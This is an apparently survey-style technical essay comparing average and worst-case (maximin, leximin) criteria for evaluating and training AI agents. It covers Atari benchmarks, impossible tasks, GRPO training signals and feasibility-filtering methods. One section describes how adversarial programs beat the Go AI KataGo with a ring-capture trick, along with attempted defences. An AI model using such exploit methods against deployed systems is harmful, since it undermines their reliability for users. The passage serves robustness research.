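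The average is the only rule that has these properties and also keeps the same ranking when every policy receives the same bonus on one task. Maximin's ranking can change. If every policy gets one extra point on task E, both averages rise by 0.2 and P keeps its lead of 0.12. But P's worst score is now 0.9, on task D, and Q's is 0.7, so maximin switches from Q to P. Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores measure. If they are success rates, an extra point on one task has no sensible interpretation. If they are returns measured from the level of a random policy, the researcher has chosen where zero lies on each task, and another reasonable choice could change which policy maximin selects.

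Maximin, in turn, is the only rule that adds three other properties to the shared ones:

- Duplicating a task doesn't change the choice.
- A policy that is among the best through a whole series of ever smaller changes in the scores is still among the best at the limit.
- If two policies tie for best, a policy whose score on each task is halfway between theirs is also among the best.

The second of these properties, Milnor's continuity, concerns small changes in the scores, and maximin satisfies it. Harsanyi criticizes maximin for violating "continuity", but he means continuity in the probabilities. Under maximin, an outcome with a one-in-a-billion chance can determine the choice, but it has no effect once its chance is zero.

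The halfway condition excludes some more optimistic rules. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, with weight α on the best. With α = 0, this is maximin. P's Hurwicz score is higher than Q's once α exceeds 0.625. Suppose two other policies score (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) on three tasks. Each has a Hurwicz score of α, but the policy halfway between them, which scores (0, 0.5, 0.5), has a Hurwicz score of α/2, which is lower than both for any α above 0.

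A rule that ignores the names of the tasks can't both ignore duplicated tasks and reward every improvement, though both would be desirable. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) contains a short proof. It starts with two tasks and two policies, one scoring (0, 1) and the other (1, 0). If names don't matter, the policies are equally good. Splitting the second task into two identical copies changes the scores to (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). If duplicates don't matter, the policies are still equally good. Swapping the names of the first and third tasks for the second policy then changes its scores to (0, 0, 1), again without affecting how good it is. The rule therefore rates (0, 1, 1) no higher than (0, 0, 1), although (0, 1, 1) is better on the middle task and equal on the others.

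Choosing either criterion means giving up one of these properties. Duplicate tasks can change the average, which is a minor problem if the task list reflects real frequencies and a serious one if it reflects whatever tasks were easy to build. Under maximin, some improvements do not raise the score.

### Breaking ties by the next-worst task

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, restores that guarantee. It compares the two policies' lowest scores first. If those scores are equal, it compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, until it finds a difference. The scores compared at each stage may come from different tasks. For example, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) beats (0.4, 0.2, 0.8) because both have a lowest score of 0.2, but the first has a higher next-lowest score, 0.5 compared with 0.4.

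| Property | Average | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| An improvement on one task, with no loss elsewhere, always counts | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bonus for every policy on one task leaves the choice unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| Duplicating a task leaves the choice unchanged | No | Yes | Not always |
| The choice is continuous in the scores | Yes | Yes | No |

Maximin treats the Prisoner's Dilemma agent that defected most of the time as equal to a more cooperative policy that has the same worst score and earns more with the other partners. Leximin would have picked the cooperative policy.

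Leximin also changes the answer in one of Harsanyi's own cases. A doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, who would gain several months. Harsanyi takes Rawls's principle to require treating the cancer patient, the less fortunate of the two. But if one compares only how long each patient has left to live, the worst result is the same either way, because the untreated patient dies. Leximin then compares the outcomes for the treated patient and favours treating the otherwise healthy one, since a full recovery gives more time than a few months. Harsanyi notes that Rawls favoured leximin where a more specific principle was needed.

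Maskin shows that leximin uses only the order of the outcomes, not the size of the gaps between them. This is convenient when a researcher can say which of two results is better but not by how much. It also leaves leximin open to Harsanyi's main objection. If one policy scores 0.101 on its worst task and another scores 0.100, leximin ranks the first higher, however much better the second does on the other tasks. Measured scores are rarely exactly equal, so in practice random error in the estimates will often decide the ranking before the second-worst task is considered.

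### Universal intelligence as a weighted average

One of the best-known formal definitions of general intelligence is an average. Legg and Hutter (2005), in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, define intelligence informally as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They develop the formal version at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

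intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program can simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a complexity of 20 bits about one in a million.

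The true task distribution is unknown, so this approach uses a stipulated one. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. The weights add up to at most 1, so the weighted sum is finite even with infinitely many environments.

An agent can be highly intelligent by this definition and still fail completely in some environments. Total failure in an environment of complexity 20 lowers its score by at most about a millionth of a point. That seems reasonable for a general concept of intelligence, since every person also has things they can't do. However, the weights have little to do with what people need. A very important task may require a long program and so receive almost no weight. The exact weights also depend on the programming language, and no algorithm can compute K for every environment, so the measure is more useful as a definition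 than as a test.

### What the Atari averages hid

The Atari benchmark gives each agent a human-normalised score on every game, where 0% is the level of a random policy and 100% is a human benchmark. For years researchers mostly compared agents by the mean or median of these scores. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues set out to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, and compared Agent57 with R2D2 and MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model:

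| Statistic over 57 games | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Games above human level | 57 | 52 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and median but the lowest result on all the other rows. The capped mean clips each score to between 0% and 100%, so extra points on games the agent has mastered don't count. MuZero scores 27,469% on Beam Rider but does no better than a random policy on Venture.

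MuZero's failures barely affect its mean score of 5,662, to which Beam Rider alone contributes 482 points. Raising the six games on which MuZero isn't above human level from 0% to 100% would add less than 11 points, the same as a 2.2% improvement on Beam Rider. A team trying to raise the mean would therefore have almost no reason to work on Venture.

The mean and the worst-game score are dominated by different games, partly because scores are measured relative to human players, who were already close to the limit on Skiing but far from it on Beam Rider. On Skiing the random score is −17,098, the human score is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so a perfect agent would get only 108%. No agent's worst-game score on this benchmark can be higher than that, while the mean can reach thousands of percent.

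Agent57 needed much more training for its last few games than for the rest. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion to do so on Skiing. A variant of R2D2 with a similar controller had a higher mean (5,462%) and median (2,358%) than Agent57 but fell short of the human benchmark on three games. Someone who wanted high scores on most games could reasonably prefer that variant.

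*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reduced the training needed with an agent called MEME, which passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in 390 million frames. After a billion frames, MEME's 5th percentile was 119%, slightly above Agent57's, but its mean of 4,087% and median of 1,185% were both below Agent57's. The paper recalculates MuZero's mean as 4,998%, which is lower than the figure in the Agent57 paper but still the highest mean of the three agents.

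These results describe learning algorithms more than single policies. MEME, like Agent57, trains a new network for each game, so success on all 57 games shows that the same method works on each. Kapturowski and colleagues leave it to future work to match these results with one set of network weights for every game. Limited capacity and interference between tasks would matter most in that setting.

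The interquartile mean, which Rishabh Agarwal and co-authors recommended in 2021, doesn't reveal such failures either. It pools the scores from all games and training runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. This removes the influence of results like MuZero's on Beam Rider and gives steadier estimates than the median when there are only a few runs. It is suited to comparing algorithms on typical games, but all of MuZero's failures fall in the lowest quarter, which it drops. In Kapturowski and colleagues' figures, MuZero's 25th percentile is 276%, so with one score per game, raising every failed game to human level would not change the interquartile mean.

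### Simple mazes and weak Go players

An average can also hide failures on tasks that nobody thought to include. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues at DeepMind studied agents that had reached human-level average performance at finding a goal in randomly generated 3D mazes. They searched for the maze layouts on which the agents did worst, and found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all. Other agents, including some with very different network architectures, failed in the same mazes, so the failures weren't just accidents of one training run.

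Go is the most striking case. If each opponent is a task, as in the work on unfamiliar partners, a program's win rate against ordinary opponents is an average. By that measure KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is superhuman. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. Their best attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

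Human amateurs easily beat the attacking program at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to surround one of the attacker's groups with a ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger in time. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Go should have been a favourable case for the idea that a policy with a good average also has a good worst case. A perfect player who starts from a winning position beats every opponent, so the best policy on average is also the best against the hardest opponent. Strong play against ordinary opponents therefore can't require vulnerability to the ring attack. The vulnerability must come from how the programs learn. KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, so it rarely faces play as strange as the attacker's.

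Later attempts to fix the weakness have helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The resulting network stopped losing to the original attacker, but a new one beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
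- Nine rounds of training against a succession of attackers produced a program that beat all the earlier ones. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the same level of search, after using about a quarter as much computing power as the defender.
- A program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, lost 78% of games at that level.

Another design, *ResTNet* (2024), combines a transformer with the older type of network and significantly reduced the original attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this type as more robust but still vulnerable. They also found that defending against any fixed attack is easy. It is harder to prepare for undiscovered attacks, including new versions of the ring that look almost the same to a human player.

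Researchers have also applied similar searches to the kind of generative model that underlies chatbots. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests models that continue a sequence of chess moves. One adversary plays the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another opponent plays random legal moves, which gives a result closer to an average over positions.

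KataGo's average is still the relevant number for someone who wants a strong practice partner, because ordinary players don't build rings on purpose. It stops being a good forecast once an opponent can learn the program's weakness and then choose games that exploit it. The task distribution then depends on the policy, so data on past opponents can't supply the weights for the average.

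## Why does the minimum give no learning signal when a task is impossible or very hard?

Stooke and colleagues objected that the infimum gives no learning signal when some tasks are impossible or extremely hard. For impossible tasks, the proof takes one line. Suppose that scores can't fall below 0 and that every policy scores 0 on some task F. Then, for every policy π,

worst(π) = min { s₁(π), …, s₅(π), 0 } = 0

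Adding F to the five-task example gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three policies now tie under the maximin rule, including the one that can't do anything. The averages of P and Q fall by a sixth, but their order stays the same. The worst-task guarantee is still correct, since every policy scores 0 on F, but it no longer helps anyone choose between the policies.

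This assumes that a score of 1 stands for a fixed success threshold. If 1 stood for the best achievable return, as in the original example, the score on F would be 0/0, and the benchmark's designer would need a separate rule for it.

When a task is impossible, maximin can prefer a worse policy instead of merely rating policies as tied. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two policies and two environments. One policy scores 0 in both. The other scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. Maximin picks the policy that never succeeds because its lowest score is 0, while the other policy's is −1.

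Ordinary reward functions can produce the same effect. In a simulated robot task from *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), the robot earns 4 points for reaching its goal, loses 4 for a collision and loses 0.01 at every step. If walls seal off the goal, a robot that searches for it and crashes can score lower than one that barely moves.

### A task with a low ceiling

The criterion also loses most of its information when a task is possible but no policy can do well on it. If no policy can score above c on that task, no policy's worst-task score can be above c.

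In the corridor example, even the best policy succeeds only about 3% of the time if the agent slips on half its steps. Suppose F is this corridor, scored by success rate, and both P and Q walk right. Both then have a worst-task score of 0.03. Their worst-task scores would not change if P raised its score on E from 0.1 to 1.0, or if Q's scores on the other five tasks all fell to 0.03.

Below the ceiling, the criterion does still rank policies, but only by their performance on F.

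Leximin, which breaks ties by the next-worst task, works well if F is strictly impossible. Every attempt at F scores 0, so P and Q tie on F and leximin compares P's 0.1 with Q's 0.6. It is much less useful if F is possible but has a low maximum score, because random error in the measured scores on F will usually decide the ranking.

### The gradient of a minimum

Ties are a problem for someone comparing finished policies. Training has a separate problem, which concerns the gradient: the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters θ raises the objective fastest. As long as a single task j has the lowest score,

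∇ worst(θ) = ∇ sⱼ(θ)

A small enough change in θ leaves j as the worst task, so the other tasks don't affect the gradient. If j is the impossible task F, its score is 0 for every θ, so the gradient is zero. The network then stops changing, even if it could still learn a lot from tasks A to E.

Either problem can occur without the other. Two policies with success rates of 0.001 and 0.002 on their worst task do not tie, and a tester could tell them apart with about 12,000 attempts each. Training might still stall, because a typical batch of attempts contains no success. If training raises the average instead of the minimum, the agent learns nothing from the sixth of its attempts that go to F, but it keeps learning from the other five tasks.

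In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles, and raised the weight of whichever kind had the lowest reward. Under this strict worst-case objective, nearly all the weight quickly moved to the current worst task, and the arithmetic puzzles got almost none for long periods. The model could learn all three kinds, so the weight moved whenever another kind became the worst. If one task had been impossible, the weight would presumably have stayed on it permanently. Ramesh and colleagues went on to use smoother weights.

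### An adversary that builds impossible mazes

The danger is greater when a program designs the tasks, because it can create impossible ones that nobody chose to include. Dennis and colleagues tested this with mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. An adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks, and the agent had to find the goal while seeing only a small area around itself.

In the maximin arm of the study, the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's return. An agent that reached the goal earned

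1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and one that didn't earned 0. Even the slowest success is therefore worth 0.1 to the agent, so the adversary does better by walling off the goal than by building any maze that the agent can solve. A solvable maze that defeats the agent is just as good for the adversary, but only until the agent learns to solve it.

The maximin adversary built mazes with unreachable goals, and the agents it trained learned to solve mazes about as complex as those solved by agents trained on randomly placed walls. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. The maximin agents solved a maze called Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved a harder one called Maze. Agents trained on random walls solved neither, so the maximin agents had learned slightly more. Agents trained with PAIRED, the paper's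 own method, which rewards the adversary for regret, solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%.

In a second experiment, the adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, the adversary's strength grew from a tenth of the robot's to equal strength. At full strength, the adversary could make hopping impossible, and it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of the run.

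### Choosing tasks by failure rate

The Oxford study by Rutherford and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. Their method generates thousands of random levels for the simulated robot, scores the current policy's performance on each, and trains on the levels with the highest scores. One scoring rule was the failure rate, 1 − p, where p is the policy's success rate on the level, which always favours the levels where the policy does worst.

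When the researchers allowed only solvable levels, this rule matched the best method in the paper on both the policy's own worst levels and a hand-designed set. When they allowed any level, it performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable ones. The paper gives no figures for the second result, so the size of the drop is unknown. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, which suggests that concentrating on failures is not harmful in itself.

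The paper's preferred score for a level is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that level. The score multiplies the chance of a success to learn from by the room for improvement, so it is 0 for impossible levels and for mastered ones, and it peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time. The levels selected with this score had an average success rate of 59%.

Another test used a score close to the failure rate, but set to 0 for levels with no successes. This score did about as well as p(1 − p) on the robot task but worse in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with more varied rules. Dropping levels with no successes removes the impossible ones, but it also removes levels that the policy could have solved with better luck.

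### When success is possible but rare

If a policy succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | 8 attempts all fail | 64 attempts all fail | 1,000 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 43% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 53% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | 94% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

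At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Until the first success, if only success is rewarded, the training algorithm receives the same data as it would from an impossible task.

The true gradient is also small in these cases, though it isn't zero. If a single parameter controls the success rate p through a standard logistic curve, the slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is about 250 times smaller at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 than at one half. A maximin trainer therefore concentrates training on the tasks where each attempt is least likely to teach the agent anything.

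### Groups in which every attempt fails

This problem is now a familiar one in training language models to solve maths problems, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model attempt the same problem several times, and then compares the attempts:

advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward of the group

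Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0 and the group contributes nothing. The same is true if all eight succeed.

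*ThinkPrior* (2026) calls such groups silent and gives their probability as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ for a group of size G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.01. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three methods besides GRPO, including the one the paper proposes, also give no gradient when every attempt at a problem fails.

Silent groups cause two more problems when training on the worst task. Ramesh and colleagues note that the GRPO objective can be zero both when the model fails completely and when it is perfect, so a program that picks the worst task by comparing losses can confuse the two. They compare rewards instead. They also found that the pattern puzzles produced many more silent groups than the logic puzzles, so giving the pattern puzzles more weight added less training on them than intended. To address this, they keep drawing problems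 until each task has supplied enough groups with mixed results, up to a limit that the program would always reach on an impossible task.

How common all-fail groups are depends heavily on the model and the problems:

- Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a standard set of about 17,000 maths problems. It produced a correct answer to fewer than half of them in 32 attempts each.
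- In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), a model that handles both images and text failed all four attempts on about 26% of some 8,000 training problems.
- Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, gave a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, eight attempts at each of about 78,000 maths problems. It failed every attempt on 6.3% of them and had mixed results on 12.2%. It solved the rest every time, so most of its silent groups came from problems that were too easy.

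If each problem counts as a task, gpt-oss-120b has a measured score of 0 on 6.3% of the 78,000 tasks, or nearly 5,000. Its worst-task score on this collection is then 0, the same as that of a model that can't do any mathematics.

Some of these failures come from the test conditions. On a harder subset of the same problems, raising the maximum answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cut the share of problems on which every attempt failed from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many of the failed answers had reached the 16,000-token limit before they were finished.

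*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of training problems on which every attempt fails and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that the lack of learning signal from these problems lowers performance, since a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

### Hints and partial solutions

If the model never succeeds from the beginning of a problem, the trainer can start it partway through. Qu and colleagues took 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each, they looked for the shortest opening section of a known solution that let the model finish correctly at least once. They then trained on an equal mixture of problems with and without these hints, and tested the model without hints.

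| Training problems | Success per attempt on the hard set | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with hints + 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

In the first row, the original model solved a few of these problems when the researchers tested it again, so 128 failures don't prove that a problem is impossible. This helps explain the second row. A group of attempts that all fail gives no learning signal, but once a rare success occurs, training can reinforce it, and the success rate may rise quickly. Hints raised the per-attempt success rate by only about two percentage points when the model trained on hard problems alone, but they helped much more when the mixture also included easy problems.

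Other remedies did worse. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its answers increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training the model to copy full written solutions left its success rate at 2.0% per attempt.

A fixed hint makes the task too easy as the model improves. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the hints' length during training to keep the success rate near 50%, and withdraws them towards the end. With the same amount of compute, not counting a one-off calibration, this gave 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on unseen hard problems for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 1.6 times for one with 1.7 billion.

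A hint can come from a different problem. Lu, Kumar and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt and showed it one simpler, related problem with a worked solution. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once. But the gains on general benchmarks can be much smaller. In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report*, partial solutions raised the average on one collection of tests from 79.4 to 80.1.

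All these methods require someone to already have a correct solution to the problem or to a simpler version of it. They can make a very hard task learnable, but they can't help with task F.

### Partial credit and easier tasks

Graded rewards make exact ties less likely. If a robot earns some reward for each step towards its goal, two failed attempts usually have different returns, and the algorithm can learn from the difference. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a possible example. GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, and the researchers had to give it 1,000. They used the same 30 for a different method, which compares slightly altered copies of the whole model by their graded scores on ten prompts at a time. The paper suggests that ties were unlikely under this method, but it did not measure how many GRPO groups gave no learning signal.

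Partial credit isn't always enough. *InfoFlow* (2025) trains agents to search for information and rewards them for reaching sub-goals. Many of its harder problems still went unsolved in every attempt, so it also gives hints after five turns. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph path-finding task that their model never solved at first. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for variety or better assignment of credit to individual steps all failed.

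Partial credit also does little to improve evaluation when the worst task is impossible. It breaks the tie between P and Q on task F by ranking them on how close each came to an unreachable goal, but we can infer almost nothing from that ranking about how they perform on tasks A to E.

Prakash and Buvanesh got a model to solve a hard task by adding easier examples of the same task to the training set, without changing the algorithm. The model learned the easier examples first and eventually solved the hard version. A single network handles all the tasks, so training on one can raise the success rate on another whose own gradient is zero. The strict worst-task objective prevents this because it gives the easier tasks no weight while the hard one remains the worst.

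Qu and colleagues got the opposite result. When they added 1,000 easy problems without hints, the success rate on their hard set fell from 13.6% to 2.2%. They attribute this to interference, in which the model kept improving on problems it could already solve at the expense of the rest. The results may differ because of how closely the easy tasks resemble the hard one. Prakash and Buvanesh used easier versions of a single task, whereas Qu and colleagues mixed different maths problems. When Qu and colleagues paired one hard problem with one easy one in a smaller experiment, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one much more than a closely related one did.

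## Can impossible tasks be identified and left out?

If the developer deletes task F from the list, the worst-task scores of P and Q return to 0.1 and 0.6, and maximin ranks Q above P again. The same fix works for any impossible task the developer can identify, but identifying them is hard because a weak policy fails at both impossible tasks and very difficult ones.

### Successes prove more than failures

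*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that success is stronger evidence of feasibility than failure is of impossibility. Under deterministic dynamics, the same actions from the same start always have the same result, so one success proves that a task is feasible. A failure may only mean that the policy is poor. Further failures make impossibility more likely but never prove it, as Qu and colleagues' maths problems showed.

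When outcomes are random, a single success is weak evidence that a task is feasible. In the corridor where the agent slips on half its steps, the best policy succeeds about 3% of the time, so one lucky attempt would class a nearly impossible task as feasible. The tester therefore needs a threshold, for example that the best policy succeeds at least half the time. The corridor meets this threshold if the slip probability is no higher than about 0.13.

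At a slip probability of 0.15, the best policy succeeds 44% of the time, so the task is infeasible by this standard. But in ten attempts it has a 48% chance of succeeding at least five times. With 100 attempts, the chance of succeeding at least half the time is about 15%, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 5,000. Randomness thus adds a second kind of error, and avoiding it takes many attempts per task.

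### Computing the answer

In some domains, a program can tell whether a task is possible without anyone attempting it. To check a maze, the program marks the agent's starting cell, then every open cell next to a marked one, and continues until it finds no new cells. If the goal is still unmarked, walls cut it off. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues have at most 169 cells, so the check takes very little compute. It also gives the length of the shortest path, which the program can compare with the step limit. An adversary restricted to mazes that pass the check could not wall off the goal.

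A search like this needs an exact model of the environment that is small enough to explore. A simulated robot's joint positions are continuous, so there is no short list of cells to mark. The search also shows only that a route exists, and an agent that sees just its surroundings may be unable to find it in time.

### Penalising the adversary

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, let the adversary propose impossible tasks but make it costly to do so. Their method, FARR, calls a task feasible if the best policy for that task alone reaches an expected return of at least λ, a number that the developer chooses. The adversary's reward is then

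- the negative of the agent's return, if the task is feasible
- −C, a large penalty, if it isn't.

If C exceeds any return the agent could earn, the adversary always does worse by choosing an infeasible task than a feasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that the solution then also solves the maximin game restricted to feasible tasks, without anyone having to list those tasks in advance.

In their illustration, a robot must decide whether to try to fetch a bowl hidden in one of three cabinets. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The robot loses points for a failed attempt. Under plain maximin, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, and the robot learns never to try. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 500, the adversary moves the bowl to the middle cabinet, and the robot learns always to try.

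To apply the rule, FARR has to estimate the best achievable return on each task. It maintains a growing set of policies and a growing set of tasks. Each round, it trains a new policy on the current mixture of tasks, adds three random tasks, and trains a separate agent on each new task. FARR uses that agent's return to judge whether the task is feasible. It then recalculates the adversary's best mixture of tasks and the best mixture of policies against it.

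Lanier and colleagues give two ways to choose λ. The developer can set it to the lowest return an ideal agent would get in any situation it will actually face, or to the return below which the developer doesn't care what the agent does. For example, the developer may not care where a warehouse robot goes if there is no route to its shelf. If neither method gives a number, the developer has to search for one, which may still be easier than choosing limits for dozens of environment settings.

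The choice of λ also affects what the worst-task score means. If λ is a success rate of 0.9, the set includes corridors with slip probabilities up to about 0.02, compared with 0.37 if λ is 0.1. The best policy's worst-task score over the remaining corridors is exactly λ in both cases, so the score reflects the developer's threshold as much as the agent's ability.

### What FARR's experiments found

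The first experiment used Lava World, a 5-by-5 grid in which lava surrounds a small platform. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches a hidden goal or has taken 20 steps. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the attempt ends, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, goals in lava are infeasible and all others are feasible. Lanier and colleagues could work out the feasible set exactly, so they knew which tasks to test on.

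The maximin adversary always put the goal in lava, and the agent learned to jump in immediately. Training on random goals led to the same behaviour because most possible goals are in lava. Every policy scores the same on task F, but when the goal is in lava, the agent loses 15 points if it jumps in and 20 if it spends the whole attempt searching the platform. Since the agent can't see whether the goal is in lava, it learns to jump every time, which saves five points on impossible tasks but ruins its performance on feasible ones. FARR's agent had the best worst-task return on the feasible goals.

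Lava World also shows that tasks can be feasible separately but not together. An agent that knew the goal could walk straight to it, but no single route reaches every hidden goal quickly. The left-or-right example has the same structure. FARR's feasibility test checks one task at a time, so a single policy may not be able to reach λ on every task that passes.

Lanier and colleagues also ran a harder test on three simulated robots. The adversary chose the distribution of random pushes to the robot's torso, and some distributions made progress virtually impossible. To find the feasible ones, they trained seven agents on each of 121 settings, for a total of 847 training runs per robot. They tried three values of λ for each robot. FARR produced policies that did well on the worst feasible setting, while maximin training failed consistently. Training on random settings worked in some cases, such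 as Hopper with λ = 600, but left weaknesses in others.

So and colleagues criticise FARR's estimate of the best return because it requires training a new agent for every candidate task, which takes a lot of compute. An agent trained only on one hard task may also never solve it, even if it would have done so after practising on easier tasks. FARR then penalises the adversary for proposing a feasible task. The robot experiments would not have revealed this mistake, because the 847 runs used to determine which settings were feasible followed the same training procedure.

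### The largest set of safe tasks

At MIT, So and colleagues developed Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE) for problems in which the agent only has to stay out of unsafe states. Instead of training an agent for each task, FGE searches for the largest set of tasks on which one policy never fails.

The paper's main example is a car that must not hit the one in front. Each task sets the strongest acceleration or braking that the road allows, which is lower in bad weather, and the speed at which the gap is closing at the start. If the car in front keeps a constant speed, a car closing at speed v and braking at rate a uses up v²/(2a) of the gap. With a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes 25 metres, so the task is feasible. On ice, where braking is limited to 2 m/s², it takes 100 metres, and no policy can prevent the crash. An adversary free to choose any task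 would pick a snowstorm and a high speed, and the agent would never learn to drive in good weather.

The policy receives the task's settings as an input, so it can behave differently in each task. Unlike in Lava World, if every task in a set is feasible on its own, then some single policy is safe on all of them.

For robots, no simple formula separates feasible tasks from the rest, so FGE trains a neural network to classify them. It can't use ordinary training data, because the "infeasible" labels are unreliable. Instead, it keeps a list of every task that any version of the policy has ever completed safely. A share α of the classifier's training examples comes from this list, always with the label "feasible". The rest are recent attempts, which it labels by their result. For a task on the list, a perfectly trained classifier would output

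[α·d + (1 − α)·r·s] / [α·d + (1 − α)·r]

where d is the task's frequency on the list, r its frequency in recent training, and s the current policy's success rate on it. Suppose α is 0.5 and the two frequencies are equal. A task that the policy once solved but now always fails gets 0.5, which is just enough to count as feasible under the paper's settings. A classifier trained only on recent attempts would give it 0.

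An impossible task is never solved, so the ideal classifier outputs 0 for it and never calls it feasible. However, it also outputs 0 for a feasible task that no version of the policy has solved. Impossible tasks are guaranteed to be excluded only if training is perfect. A real network extrapolates from neighbouring tasks and can mistake an impossible task for a feasible one, or the reverse.

FGE then draws its training tasks from three sources:

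| Source | Share of training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the classifier marks as infeasible | 88% | Find new feasible tasks |
| Feasible tasks on which the policy was doing badly | 10% | Stop the policy from losing skills |
| The original task distribution | 2% | Keep every task possible |

FGE spends most of its time on tasks that look impossible, because some of them are feasible tasks it hasn't solved yet, and the only way to find those is to try. It keeps impossible tasks out of the second source, which it uses for worst-case training. In each round, a second classifier predicts where the current policy will fail, and FGE adds the known-feasible task with the highest predicted chance of failure to a rehearsal list. FGE samples evenly from the whole list, including the worst tasks from earlier rounds, which prevents training from swinging between whichever tasks are currently worst.

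The search can be inefficient. In one test environment, a simple falling game, 90% of starting positions are easy, 0.01% are hard and 9.99% are impossible. Once the policy has mastered the easy ones, only one in a thousand exploration attempts goes to a hard position. That still gives the hard positions about nine times their original share of training.

### How FGE compared with other methods

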